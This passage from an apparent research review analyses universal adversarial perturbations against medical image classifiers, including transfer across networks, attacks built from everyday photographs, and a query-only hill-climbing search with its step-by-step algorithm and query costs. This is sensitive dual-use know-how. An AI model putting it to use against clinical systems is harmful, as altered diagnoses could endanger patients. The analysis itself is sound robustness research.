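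Weng and colleagues ran a similar test with newer attacks, using ResNet-50 and VGG-19 as sources. Patterns made for VGG-19 transferred better to VGG-16, again a close relative, while those made for ResNet-50 transferred better to DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet and ResNet-18. Patterns from a trained generator network transferred better than patterns optimised directly. GoogLeNet was relatively hard to fool with any of the attacks, whereas the hardest targets in the 2017 table were VGG-16 and VGG-19, except when the source was the other VGG network. A network's resistance to transferred patterns therefore seems to depend on the attack.

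### Much less transfer in the 2021 medical test

Hirano and colleagues tested the non-targeted $L_2$ patterns they had made on Inception V3 on the other architectures. The paper's text gives only average fooling rates, and the individual rates are in a supplement. The last column below is an average calculated from the random controls in the white-box tests of the six other architectures. All figures are percentages.

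| Images | Fooling rate on Inception V3 | Average on other architectures | Average random control on those architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 92.2 | about 45 | 10.4 |
| OCT scans | 70.2 | about 2 | 1.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 81.7 | about 10 | 3.8 |

On OCT scans, the transferred patterns changed hardly more predictions than noise did. On chest X-rays, they changed about 54 of 540 predictions, compared with about 20 for noise. On skin lesions, the fooling rate was 45%, more than four times the rate for noise and not far below the ImageNet average. Hirano and colleagues call this "weak transferability", but it would still be a serious failure in a clinic. Ordinary moles make up two thirds of the lesions, so changing the prediction for every lesion that isn't a mole would give a fooling rate of only about 33%. The patterns must therefore have changed the predictions for a good number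 of moles too.

An average over several targets can hide large differences between them. A fooling rate of 40% on one network and 4% on the other five would also average 10%. Inception ResNet V2 is the obvious candidate for a higher rate because it shares part of its design with Inception V3.

The targeted patterns made on Inception V3 did no better than the baseline on the other architectures, with success rates of about 10% for melanoma, 25% for the OCT classes and 50% for the chest X-ray classes. However, the targeted patterns for skin lesions and chest X-rays were only half the size of the non-targeted ones, so the two kinds of attack weren't tested under equal conditions. The targeted patterns may also have changed predictions without raising the success rate, because a pattern can push images into classes other than the one the attacker wanted.

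The appearance of perturbations is a weak guide to whether they transfer between models. Hirano and colleagues had expected poor transfer because the patterns for different architectures looked different. But the original ImageNet work produced five patterns for GoogLeNet that had almost no numerical overlap, and all five fooled it. Park and colleagues suspect that such patterns have much the same content, arranged differently.

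The choice of source model may have contributed to the low rates. Inception V3 descends from GoogLeNet, which was the weakest source in the 2017 table. The averages might have been higher if Hirano and colleagues had made the patterns on VGG16. Their conclusion that universal perturbations are "architecture-specific" is based on one source architecture and one simple attack.

### Few classes and greyscale images

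Hirano and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference from ImageNet. Their datasets have two to seven classes instead of 1,000, and two of the three are greyscale. The skin-lesion result fits both explanations, but because that dataset is in colour and also has the most classes, the study can't separate their effects.

Transfer was higher for chest X-rays, with two classes, than for OCT scans, with four, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fewer classes meant less transfer. Fewer classes could plausibly have that effect. In a network with 1,000 classes, most images have a similar class nearby, such as another breed of dog, so even a poorly aimed perturbation can change the prediction, whereas a network with two classes has only one boundary to cross.

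The evidence on colour is mixed. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes a generator network trained on chest X-rays to produce perturbations that fool ChexNet, a chest X-ray classifier. The perturbations fooled ImageNet networks much more often than Gaussian noise did. Greyscale training images therefore do not prevent transfer, at least with that kind of attack. But the ImageNet networks classify colour photographs into 1,000 classes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a greyscale classifier with few classes would be as easy to fool.

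A third possibility is that transfer rates differ because the patterns differ in absolute strength. The root-mean-square change was about 6.6 grey levels for skin lesions, 5.5 for chest X-rays and 3.0 for OCT scans, and the transfer rates of 45%, 10% and 2% follow the same order. The results for the random controls also follow this order, which suggests that the skin-lesion classifiers are also easier to disturb in general.

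A linear model shows how these factors interact. Suppose that two classifiers, A and B, each compute one score from an image, with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$. The $L_2$ pattern of size $\xi$ that lowers A's score the most is $v=-\xi\,w_A/\|w_A\|_2$. Added to an image, it changes B's score by

$$w_B\cdot v=-\,\xi\,\|w_B\|_2\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two sets of weights. If the weights point the same way, the pattern works as well on B as a pattern made for B. If they are at right angles, it does nothing. A random pattern of the same size typically shifts B's score by $\xi\|w_B\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values.

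For a greyscale image of 299 by 299 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is 299. With $\cos\theta=0.1$, the transferred pattern would have a tenth of the effect of B's own pattern but about 30 times the effect of noise. Whether it changes many predictions depends on how far the images are from B's boundary. A low transfer rate can therefore mean that the two models respond to different directions, or that their directions partly align but the pattern is too small to move many images across B's boundary.

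Testing each pattern at several strengths would help to distinguish these cases. Park and colleagues multiplied a universal perturbation by increasing factors on everyday photographs and found that its success rose even on a network it was not made for. One could test the explanations based on colour and classes by retraining the same networks on greyscale versions of the skin-lesion photographs, or with the seven classes merged into benign and malignant.

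### The fundus study

The other medical test used fundus photographs, and its results look very different. Mukherjee and colleagues trained seven networks to grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative). They started from ImageNet weights and trained first on EyePACS 2015, which has 35,126 photographs, 73.5% of them showing no retinopathy. Then they froze every layer except the last and continued training on the APTOS 2019 photographs. Before training, they cropped the black borders, scaled the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, cut them to a circle and smoothed them with a Gaussian filter.

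For each network, they split the APTOS training images into two parts and ran the original loop on one part until the fooling rate passed 90%. They then added each network's pattern to the test images and tested all seven networks on each perturbed set.

#### Quadratic kappa

The formula for quadratic kappa, which Mukherjee and colleagues used to measure the damage, is

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}} .$$

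Here, $O_{ij}$ is the share of photographs that the clinicians put in grade $i$ and the network in grade $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, which is the clinicians' share for grade $i$ times the network's share for grade $j$. An error of one grade counts 1, and an error of four grades counts 16. Mukherjee and colleagues follow a common convention and call agreement "almost perfect" above 0.8, "substantial" above 0.6, "moderate" above 0.4, "fair" above 0.2 and "slight" above 0.

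The same attack can look strong when measured by kappa and much weaker when measured by the fooling rate. If a pattern makes a network give every photograph grade 0, then $O_{ij}=E_{ij}$ in every cell and kappa is 0. But the fooling rate is only about 50%, because about half of the APTOS photographs show no retinopathy and an accurate network would grade them 0 anyway.

Suppose a pattern moves every prediction of a perfect network by one grade, upwards for grades 0 to 3 and downwards for grade 4. The fooling rate is 100%. The numerator in the formula is 1, because every error is one grade. With the APTOS class shares, the denominator is about 3.49, so kappa is $1-1/3.49$, or 0.71, which still counts as "substantial" agreement with the clinicians even though every prediction is wrong.

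#### The seven-by-seven table

Each row gives the kappa of each of the seven networks on test images with one pattern added. The last column is for an ensemble that outputs the most common of the seven networks' grades. The bold diagonal shows each network's kappa with the pattern made for it.

| Pattern made on | ConvNeXt-Tiny | DenseNet121 | EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B4 | MobileNetV3 | RegNet | ResNet18 | Ensemble |
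|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0.861 | 0.847 | 0.832 | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.815 | 0.845 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | **0.209** | 0.357 | 0.475 | 0.298 | 0.176 | 0.274 | 0.272 | 0.543 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.612 | **0.274** | 0.253 | 0.076 | 0.149 | 0.602 | 0.029 | 0.498 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.425 | 0.503 | **0.134** | 0.291 | 0.086 | 0.679 | 0.024 | 0.476 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.676 | 0.155 | 0.488 | **0.406** | 0.660 | 0.645 | 0.223 | 0.726 |
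| MobileNetV3 | 0.486 | 0.528 | 0.415 | 0.176 | **0.058** | 0.727 | 0.034 | 0.574 |
| RegNet | 0.553 | 0.508 | 0.525 | 0.158 | 0.051 | **0.417** | 0.118 | 0.554 |
| ResNet18 | 0.264 | 0.376 | 0.176 | 0.122 | 0.339 | 0.283 | **0.442** | 0.569 |

All 42 cross-model scores are below the clean scores. They average 0.34, compared with 0.28 when a network is tested on the pattern made for it and 0.83 on clean images. By this measure, the patterns did nearly as much damage to other networks as to the ones they were made for.

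These averages cover a wide range of results. The pattern made on DenseNet121 cut ResNet18's agreement with the clinicians from 0.845 to 0.029, or almost none, while the one made on MobileNetV3 cut RegNet's only from 0.815 to 0.727. Agreement varied more with the network attacked than with the network used to make the pattern. Under the other networks' patterns, ResNet18 averaged 0.12 and RegNet averaged 0.53.

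Five of the seven networks had a lower kappa under some other network's pattern than under their own. ConvNeXt-Tiny and EfficientNet-B0 were the exceptions. For MobileNetV3, the difference was less than 0.01 and means little. For ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B4, however, all six foreign patterns did more damage than the network's own. This never happened in the ImageNet table, where every network had its highest fooling rate under its own pattern. (For RegNet and ResNet18, the text of the fundus paper names a different worst pattern than its table does, but the scores involved differ by less than 0.01.)

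The use of kappa may explain part of this oddity. The loop is designed to change predictions by any number of grades, and it had already changed at least 90% of them on the images it used. ResNet18's own pattern could have shifted most predictions by one grade, leaving kappa fairly high, while another network's pattern could have changed fewer predictions but sent nearly everything to one grade, bringing kappa close to zero. Most of RegNet's predictions may also have changed under the MobileNetV3 pattern, despite its kappa of 0.727. Fooling rates for the cross-model tests would help settle this, but Mukherjee and colleagues don't report them.

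Unlike in the ImageNet results, perturbations did not transfer better between networks of similar design. EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B4 belong to the same family, but a perturbation made for either one did less damage to the other than perturbations made for most of the unrelated networks. The strongest mutual effect was between EfficientNet-B4 and DenseNet121. Among perturbations made for other networks, the one made for DenseNet121 did the most damage to EfficientNet-B4, and vice versa.

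The vote of all seven networks held up better than most single networks, with a kappa between 0.476 and 0.726. It beat every individual network under four of the seven patterns. A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the networks share, so they must have made partly different mistakes under the same pattern. Even so, every pattern lowered the ensemble's score well below its kappa of 0.855 on clean images.

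#### The missing size and the missing control

The fundus study gives no perturbation size and has no random control, which weakens its cross-model results more than its white-box ones. A large enough perturbation makes any classifier fail, whichever network it was made for, and that would look like excellent transfer. Random noise can also do harm at modest sizes, as the random controls for COVID-Net showed. ResNet18 failed under all the perturbations made for other networks, so it may just be fragile.

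The seven patterns may also differ in size, because each loop stopped when it reached its target. ResNet18's pattern took five passes through the images, the most of any, and did the most damage to other networks, with an average kappa of 0.26. EfficientNet-B4's took one pass and did the least damage, with an average kappa of 0.47. Size could explain this difference if patterns grew with each pass, but it can't fully explain the ranking, because DenseNet121's pattern also took only one pass and was the second most damaging.

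The table contains better evidence that the structure of the patterns matters. Their ranking changes with the target, whereas it would stay about the same if size alone decided the damage. ResNet18's pattern hurt ConvNeXt-Tiny much more than RegNet's did, with a kappa of 0.264 against 0.553. On MobileNetV3, RegNet's pattern did more damage, with a kappa of 0.051 against 0.339 for ResNet18's. Some real transfer is therefore probable, but without a control we can't tell how much of the average drop it explains.

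#### Why the two medical studies disagree

The 2021 study found almost no transfer on two kinds of image and the 2023 study found a lot on a third, but their results are hard to compare. The studies used different measures, attacks with different stopping rules, and perturbations whose relative size is unknown. The retinal images in the 2021 study were also OCT scans, so its 2% result is not evidence about fundus classifiers.

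How the networks were trained may also affect transfer. Hirano and colleagues retrained every layer on the medical images, which lets the weights move away from their ImageNet values. Mukherjee and colleagues froze all but the last layer for APTOS, and their description of the EyePACS stage mentions training only the new last layer. If they kept the other layers fixed in both stages, all seven networks still had their ImageNet features, and perturbations could transfer between them as they do between ImageNet networks. The finding would then be about networks with frozen features rather than fundus classifiers in general. But scores above 0.8 would be surprisingly good for features never adjusted to retinal images, so the description may be incomplete.

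With those reservations, the results are consistent with colour helping perturbations transfer between models. Transfer was substantial for the colour images (skin lesions and fundus photographs) and weak or absent for X-rays and OCT scans. The small number of classes seems to matter less, since the fundus networks have only five and perturbations still transferred between them.

### Universal patterns transfer less well than image-specific ones

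Park and colleagues found that image-specific perturbations had a higher transfer rate than universal ones on both networks they tested, for every target class. One might expect the reverse, because a pattern that works on thousands of images can't depend on the details of any one image. The team computed targeted perturbations of both kinds on their ResNet-18, with the same $L_2$ cap, and tested them on a second ResNet-18 trained from different random starting weights and on a VGG16. They counted only perturbed images that had fooled the first ResNet-18, and left out images that already belonged to the target class.

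The handicap remained even when the target had the same architecture and training data as the source and differed only in its random starting point. Park and colleagues attribute it to the features that a perturbation uses. Networks rely on many faint features that help identify a class but that a small change to the image can reverse. Networks trained on the same data learn many of the same features, so a perturbation that exploits them tends to fool other networks too. An image-specific perturbation can use whichever of these features suit its image, while a universal one is limited to the few that work against any background. In their related training test, a new network learned far less from universal perturbations than from image-specific ones, which supports this explanation.

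The result also fits the failure of the targeted medical patterns to transfer. A targeted pattern transfers only if it pushes the second model's predictions toward the same class as the first model's, whereas any change in the predictions counts in the ImageNet and fundus tables. Park and colleagues did not test non-targeted patterns, so their finding does not contradict the 52% average on ImageNet.

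### Attacks built to transfer

The strongest evidence of transfer in medical imaging comes from tissue images. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (published in June 2026, first posted in October 2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues computed one pattern on UNI2-h and tested it on six other models. On nine classes of colorectal tissue, it cut the accuracy of UNI2-h to 12.3%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy also fell on models the attack had not used, from 97.2% to 25.5% for Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% for Prov-GigaPath. Random noise with the same cap had a negligible effect. But this test favoured transfer more than the other medical tests did. All seven models are vision transformers trained on very large collections of tissue images. The pattern could change each pixel value by up to 20, which is about twice the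 $L_\infty$ cap in the 2021 attacks on skin lesions and chest X-rays if the scale runs to 255. Wang and colleagues also designed the attack to transfer, which Hirano and colleagues did not.

The same pattern also fooled two convolutional networks for tissue images, so the similarity between the models is not the full explanation. On the LC25000 dataset, the pattern reduced KimiaNet's accuracy from 92.8% to 46.9% and CSCO's from 83.1% to 20.0%.

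Wang and colleagues changed one part of their attack at a time and showed what makes a pattern transfer. While computing the pattern, their method hides random parts of it and randomly drops some of the model's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates different parts of an image. Without these two measures, the pattern became stronger against UNI2-h but weaker against the other models. Larger step sizes kept improving the attack on UNI2-h, but transfer was best at an intermediate size. Switching between several source models during the computation spread the damage more evenly over unseen models but somewhat weakened the effect on each source model. In all three cases, a pattern fitted closely to one model worked less well on others, much as a network that memorises its training images does worse on new ones.

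Perturbations also transferred better when they were optimised to push the features of the perturbed image away from those of the clean image than when they were optimised to raise the classification error. Wang and colleagues argue that classification boundaries are specific to each model, while the underlying features are largely shared. Their pattern contains dark specks that resemble cell nuclei, which every pathology model has to recognise because the size, shape and density of nuclei are central to diagnosis. It also has a faint grid that lines up with the 14-pixel squares into which the transformers divide an image. The grid could help against other transformers, but convolutional networks don't divide images this way, so the specks are the more likely reason the pattern affects them.

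The method in the 2021 medical study includes none of these measures, so an attacker who aimed for transfer might well exceed the study's rates of 2% on OCT scans and 10% on chest X-rays.

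## Attacks without medical images or without the model's weights

The white-box attacks on medical classifiers required the model's weights and medical images like those in the training set, which an outsider may not have. Two later papers from the same research group as the 2021 study each removed one of these requirements. Minagi and colleagues used everyday photographs instead of medical images, but still needed the weights. Koga and Takemoto replaced access to the weights with the model's confidence scores, while still using medical images. Both teams attacked the same skin-lesion, OCT and chest X-ray classifiers as before, so neither result covers fundus photographs.

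### Patterns computed from everyday photographs

Minagi and colleagues doubted that privacy rules, which keep most patient images out of public reach, would prevent these attacks. They reasoned that developers build medical classifiers by fine-tuning networks from ImageNet weights, and that a fine-tuned network stays close to the original, especially if it is large. It might therefore respond to a pattern in much the same way whether the underlying image is an X-ray or an everyday photograph.

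To test this, the researchers ran the usual loop with fast-gradient-sign steps on 100,000 random photographs from ImageNet, and repeated it with 100,000 from Open Images, another public collection. For the OCT and X-ray classifiers, they first converted the photographs to greyscale. The label a pneumonia classifier gives a photograph of a dog has no medical meaning, but the loop only has to change that label.

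At a perturbation size of 4%, the resulting patterns changed about 80% of Inception V3's predictions on real skin lesions and about 50% on real chest X-rays. On OCT scans, at 8%, the fooling rate was about 60% for the ImageNet pattern and about 40% for the Open Images pattern. Fooling rates on skin lesions were about 70% for ResNet50 and 30% to 50% for VGG16. For both of these models, the rates were 60% to 70% on OCT scans and about 50% on chest X-rays. All these rates were well above those for the random controls but below those for patterns computed from medical images.

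The classifiers were first trained on ImageNet. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, warn that universal attacks described as black-box often benefit from the target's training data without anyone noticing. But the classifiers had not been trained on Open Images, and attacks using it gave similar results, so earlier training on the same photographs can't be the main reason the attacks worked.

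The 50% on chest X-rays comes from predictions collapsing to "normal". The classifiers put about 80% of the photographs in the pneumonia class, so pushing everything to "normal" changes about 80% of the predictions on photographs, while pushing everything to "pneumonia" changes only about 20%. The loop therefore ends up with a pattern that pushes towards "normal". Inception V3 swapped the two diagnoses under patterns made from X-rays, but no such swap occurred with patterns made from photographs.

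### Choosing the diagnosis with photographs

The targeted attacks came closer to the white-box results. The table gives their success rates in per cent for the ImageNet and Open Images patterns, with the random control in brackets. The sizes are the same as for the non-targeted attacks.

| Target class | Inception V3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 98.8 / 99.1 (64.1) | 96.2 / 94.5 (70.2) | 86.6 / 86.9 (73.3) |
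| Melanoma | 97.1 / 96.6 (14.5) | 96.0 / 94.5 (11.8) | 10.5 / 10.4 (8.8) |
| OCT: normal | 98.2 / 99.4 (27.6) | 99.7 / 99.8 (29.3) | 92.3 / 94.0 (26.5) |
| OCT: neovascularisation | 99.2 / 99.3 (26.5) | 35.5 / 48.3 (26.1) | 98.3 / 96.2 (25.4) |
| Chest: normal | 97.6 / 97.0 (55.7) | 100 / 99.8 (54.4) | 95.7 / 94.3 (54.8) |
| Chest: pneumonia | 60.0 / 62.8 (45.0) | 75.3 / 79.8 (46.1) | 72.3 / 68.0 (44.1) |

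Two thirds of the 36 success rates are above 90%. In the most alarming case, a pattern computed without any X-rays and aimed at "normal" made ResNet50 classify all 540 test X-rays as normal, including the 270 that showed pneumonia.

The attacks aimed at pneumonia were the weakest as a group, with success rates of 27% to 63% after correction for the random control. Minagi and colleagues again attribute this to the skewed labels. About 80,000 of the 100,000 photographs were classified as pneumonia from the start, so few were left to contribute steps. The researchers suggest controlling the mix of predicted labels, which an attacker with the weights could do by sorting the photographs first. A more careful attacker would therefore probably get higher pneumonia rates.

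They offer the same explanation for the "normal" class on OCT scans, but the attacks on that class worked on all three networks. The weak OCT result is for neovascularisation on ResNet50, and the skewed labels don't obviously account for it.

The attack failed most clearly when it targeted melanoma on VGG16. The paper's text attributes this failure to ResNet50, but the success rates in its table clearly show that it was VGG16. With either pattern, the network classified about 10% of lesions as melanoma, the same share as without a pattern. Perhaps no photograph lay within one step of "melanoma", so the loop never started. A pattern made from skin images, with the same cap and step size, had a success rate of 97.6% on this network, so a longer step might be enough to make the photographs work too.

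### Whether fine-tuning is the cause

If attacks made from photographs work because the classifier still resembles an ImageNet network, they should work less well on a classifier trained from random weights. Minagi and colleagues tested this on their Inception V3 networks trained that way, after doubling the perturbation sizes and retuning the step size. The table shows the fooling rates in per cent, with the perturbation size in brackets.

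| Images | Fine-tuned network, ImageNet pattern | Network trained from scratch, ImageNet pattern | Network trained from scratch, medical-image pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | about 80 (4%) | 50.0 (8%) | 92.7 (8%) |
| OCT scans | about 60 (8%) | 75.3 (16%) | 74.5 (16%) |
| Chest X-rays | about 50 (4%) | 22.2 (8%) | 45.9 (8%) |

The skin-lesion result supports the hypothesis best. On the network trained from scratch, the pattern made from photographs did much worse, even at twice the size. But the pattern made from skin images still fooled the network on more than 90% of lesions, so the network was easy to attack in general.

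On chest X-rays, the network trained from scratch also resisted patterns made from X-rays better than the fine-tuned network did. Part of the drop from 50% to 22.2% may therefore have occurred because the network trained from scratch is harder to fool with patterns made from any images. Relative to X-ray patterns, patterns made from photographs were only a little less effective on this network, with a rate 48% as high, compared with about 60% on the fine-tuned network.

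The OCT result is weak evidence about the cause. Both kinds of pattern reached 75%, the figure for a classifier that assigns every image to one class. An $L_\infty$ size of 16% lets each pixel change by about 40 grey levels out of 255, so the attack was probably strong enough to hide any difference between photographs and scans. The result does show that training from scratch doesn't protect against a pattern of that size.

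Fine-tuning therefore seems to make photographs more useful to an attacker, but it can't be the only reason they work. A universal perturbation may also act as a strong feature regardless of which images the attacker used to compute it. Lee and colleagues used no photographs, and their results fit this view. With GoogLeNet as the substitute, their patterns fooled other ImageNet networks on an average of 70.1% of images. Their patterns also transferred better than those from two methods that use real images.

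More worryingly, the fine-tuning hypothesis suggests that an attacker might not need the medical model either. Minagi and colleagues note that most medical classifiers are built from a few public networks, but they did not test a pattern computed on the public network alone. Wang and colleagues came close to this test in their attack on pathology models. They computed their pattern from a frozen network's features alone, and it still ruined the accuracy of the linear classifier built on those features. But that network had the same weights in the attack and in use, whereas the skin, OCT and X-ray classifiers had all their layers retrained, so the result may not carry over to them.

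### Hill climbing on confidence scores

Koga and Takemoto assumed an attacker who can submit images and see the confidence score for every class, but who has no gradients. They adapted SimBA, an existing attack that builds a perturbation for one image by trying random small changes and keeping those that help. Their version judges each change by its effect on a whole set $X$ of images. It works as follows:

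1. Classify the clean images and record their predicted classes $\hat{k}(x)$. Start with $v=0$.
2. Pick a random direction $q$ from a fixed list.
3. Subtract a small multiple of it, $v'=v-\epsilon q$, and project $v'$ back to the size limit.
4. Add $v'$ to every image in $X$ and classify them all. If the scores for the original classes have fallen overall, keep $v'$.
5. If they have not, try $v'=v+\epsilon q$ in the same way. If that fails too, leave $v$ unchanged.
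6. Return to step 2, and stop after 5,000 rounds or when every prediction has changed.

"Fallen overall" has an exact meaning. Let $p(k\mid x)$ be the score that the model gives class $k$ for image $x$. The algorithm keeps the new pattern if

$$\sum_{x\in X}p\big(\hat{k}(x)\mid x+v'\big)\;<\;\sum_{x\in X}p\big(\hat{k}(x)\mid x+v\big).$$

For a targeted attack on class $y$, the condition is that the total score for $y$ rises:

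$$\sum_{x\in X}p(y\mid x+v')\;>\;\sum_{x\in X}p(y\mid x+v).$$

A step can slightly lower the model's confidence on hundreds of images without changing any predicted label. The scores are useful because their sum still measures this progress.

The four-pixel pneumonia model from the section on computing perturbations illustrates the rule. Its clean scores were 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5, and the standard formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts a score $s$ into a confidence in pneumonia. The model's confidences in the four images' original labels add up to 2.390. Suppose the algorithm tries changing the first pixel by 0.1. Lowering the pixel lowers every score by 0.2 but leaves the sum unchanged, so the algorithm rejects the change. Raising it reduces the sum to 2.383, so the algorithm accepts. Further steps on the other pixels keep lowering the sum until all four images are in the pneumonia class and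 the sum is 2.325. The fooling rate is then 50%, and the algorithm would reject any step back.

#### Why the directions are smooth waves

The list of directions decides how long the search takes. The simplest list has one direction per pixel, but that makes 89,401 directions for a greyscale image, and changing a single pixel hardly affects the scores. Koga and Takemoto used smooth waves from the discrete cosine transform instead. For pixel row $a$ and column $b$, counted from zero, the direction with frequencies $j$ and $k$ is

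$$q_{jk}(a,b)=c_{jk}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi j(2a+1)}{2\cdot 299}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(2b+1)}{2\cdot 299}\right),$$

where $c_{jk}$ scales the wave to length 1. The full set again has 89,401 directions, but they kept only the lowest frequencies, a fraction of 28/299. If this means 28 frequencies each way, 784 directions remain for a greyscale image, and the narrowest light or dark band is about 11 pixels wide.

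Convolutional networks are sensitive to broad, low-frequency patterns, so most of the search focuses on perturbations that are likely to work. More recently, *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* reports that a search favouring low frequencies is enough to change more than 40% of initially correct answers from models including two versions of MedGemma, which answers questions about medical images.

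### How well the search worked

Koga and Takemoto attacked three of the architectures from the 2021 study. They used some of the test images to search for the perturbations, reasoning that an outsider would not have the training images, and measured the results on the rest. The perturbation size was 4% for skin lesions and chest X-rays and 8% for OCT scans. The non-targeted fooling rates, in per cent with random controls in brackets, were as follows:

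| Images and cap | Inception V3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, $L_2$ | 78.8 (13.6) | 71.9 (11.1) | 76.6 (5.3) |
| Skin, $L_\infty$ | 65.6 (10.2) | 33.9 (8.6) | 38.9 (3.6) |
| OCT, $L_2$ | 31.7 (1.6) | 5.5 (1.3) | 40.9 (0.7) |
| OCT, $L_\infty$ | 44.9 (3.3) | 69.3 (4.3) | 75.1 (2.0) |
| Chest, $L_2$ | 41.8 (2.1) | 51.5 (5.9) | 50.0 (1.8) |
| Chest, $L_\infty$ | 44.1 (2.6) | 50.9 (6.2) | 50.0 (2.4) |

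On skin lesions under the $L_2$ cap, the search came within 11 to 20 percentage points of the white-box attack, even though it uses no gradients. On chest X-rays, it made all three networks classify most images as pneumonia, but it did not find the swap of diagnoses that raised the white-box rate on Inception V3 to 81.7%.

The $L_2$ pattern for OCT scans changed only 5.5% of ResNet50's predictions. The $L_\infty$ cap is about five times looser for these dark scans, and the pattern made under it changed 69.3%. On skin lesions, the $L_\infty$ patterns were the weaker ones. They changed fewer than 40% of predictions on ResNet50 and VGG16, where white-box patterns of the same size had changed 86% to 88%. The classifiers were vulnerable at that size, so the low rates reflect the limits of the search.

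For the targeted attacks, Koga and Takemoto used whichever cap had worked better on each kind of image.

| Target class | Inception V3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 63.8 (64.8) | 76.0 (66.6) | 80.0 (72.4) |
| Melanoma | 60.9 (10.4) | 81.2 (10.6) | 79.0 (7.7) |
| OCT: normal | 27.3 (27.2) | 28.6 (28.3) | 25.1 (26.5) |
| OCT: neovascularisation | 92.2 (25.2) | 93.5 (24.8) | 97.9 (24.6) |
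| Chest: normal | 67.1 (54.4) | 53.8 (57.6) | 97.4 (51.5) |
| Chest: pneumonia | 91.8 (45.9) | 97.6 (42.4) | 97.1 (48.5) |

The attacks could produce false alarms but could rarely hide a disease. Patterns aimed at melanoma, neovascularisation or pneumonia worked on every network, with success rates of 56% to 97% after correction for the control. Patterns aimed at the harmless classes did no better than noise in five of nine cases: all three OCT attacks, the mole attack on Inception V3 and the chest attack on ResNet50. The paper's headline range of 40% to 90% excludes these failures. The major exception was VGG16 on chest X-rays, which labelled all but about nine of the 340 evaluation images "normal" and so missed at least 161 of 170 pneumonia cases.

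Koga and Takemoto suggest that a common class is hard to target because its success rate starts high, leaving little room for improvement. That could apply to moles, but not to the OCT and X-ray images, which were balanced across classes. Their other explanation, that the search has less information than a white-box attack, fits better. Using gradients and the same cap, Minagi and colleagues made all three networks classify at least 98% of OCT scans as "normal", so suitable patterns existed that the hill climbing did not find.

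#### How many images the search needs

Koga and Takemoto also varied the number of skin images used in the search for $L_2$ patterns. With 100 images, the fooling rate on new images was above 50% for Inception V3 and VGG16 and about 30% for ResNet50. With 500, it was above 60% for all three, and with 1,000 it was above 70%. The gap in fooling rate between the search images and new images shrank as the set grew, as expected if a pattern fitted to few images picks up their peculiarities.

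A hundred skin photographs are not hard to collect, but they would have to resemble the images that the classifier normally receives. The ones in this experiment came from the same dataset as the classifier's training images, so Jalwana and colleagues' warning about hidden help applies more strongly here than to the photographs from Open Images. Minagi and colleagues suggest running a query-based search on everyday photographs, which would remove the need for both medical images and the weights, but neither study tried it.

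### What the queries cost

Koga and Takemoto describe their method as needing a small number of queries but give no total. It follows from the settings. Each trial adds the candidate pattern to all $|X|$ images and classifies them, and each of the 5,000 rounds takes one or two trials, so the number of queries is between

$$5{,}000\,|X|\qquad\text{and}\qquad 10{,}000\,|X| .$$

The search took 1 to 2 million queries with 200 chest X-rays, 4 to 8 million with 800 OCT scans and 5 to 10 million with 1,000 skin lesion images. The early stop rarely reduces these totals because it requires a changed prediction on every image. The true totals are probably nearer the upper figures, since most proposals will fail once the pattern is good, and every failure uses both trials. At ten queries a second, one million queries take 28 hours and ten million take almost twelve days.

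Tuning the attack adds more runs. In the journal version, *Simple Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Koga and Takemoto (2022) chose the step size and frequency range by grid search, which requires a run for each setting. An attacker could reuse their settings or tune on a separate model, but the resulting settings might suit the target less well. The random seed made little difference to the fooling rates, so an attacker would not have to repeat the attack with different seeds.

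Their reply to the objection about the number of queries is that the attacker makes them only once, because the finished pattern works on any image. Whether this saves queries overall depends on the number of images. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* limits SimBA and two other black-box attacks to 500 queries. If an image-specific attack on a classifier also took 500 queries per image, it would take 2,000 to 20,000 images to use as many queries as a universal pattern that took 1 to 10 million. Someone who wants to alter only a few scans would therefore do better with image-specific attacks. A universal pattern also needs no queries when the attacker uses it, but the attacker has to repeat the original queries if the developer replaces the model.

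The reply also depends on the model's owner tolerating the queries. The search submits each image 5,000 to 10,000 times with slight changes, and Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) note in *You Only Query Once* that a defender can easily spot such near-duplicates. It is also unclear whether clinical systems would accept millions of outside queries.

### Cheaper searches

Willmott and colleagues avoid near-duplicates by never submitting an image more than once or twice. In the two-query version, they add a small change to the current pattern for one query and subtract it for the other. The difference between the two losses gives the slope in that direction, and they use an average over many images and directions in place of the gradient. The one-query version ranks a population of random candidates, each tested on fresh images. Both versions keep the search small by optimising a tile of 3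 by 3 or 8 by 8 pixels and repeating it across the image.

With 40,000 images and one or two queries per image, the attack fooled four ImageNet networks on 61% to 77% of images. Even 80,000 queries is at most a twelfth of what the smallest search in the medical study used. On Inception V3, the architecture that medical studies use most, the fooling rate was only 22% with one query per image and 46% with two. Forcing the network to predict a chosen class took far more queries. With 4 million, the success rate on ResNet-50 was 44% to 52%, and the attack's designers call that many queries impractical. A medical classifier has far fewer classes, so targeting one might be easier, but few attackers could find 40,000 suitable medical images.

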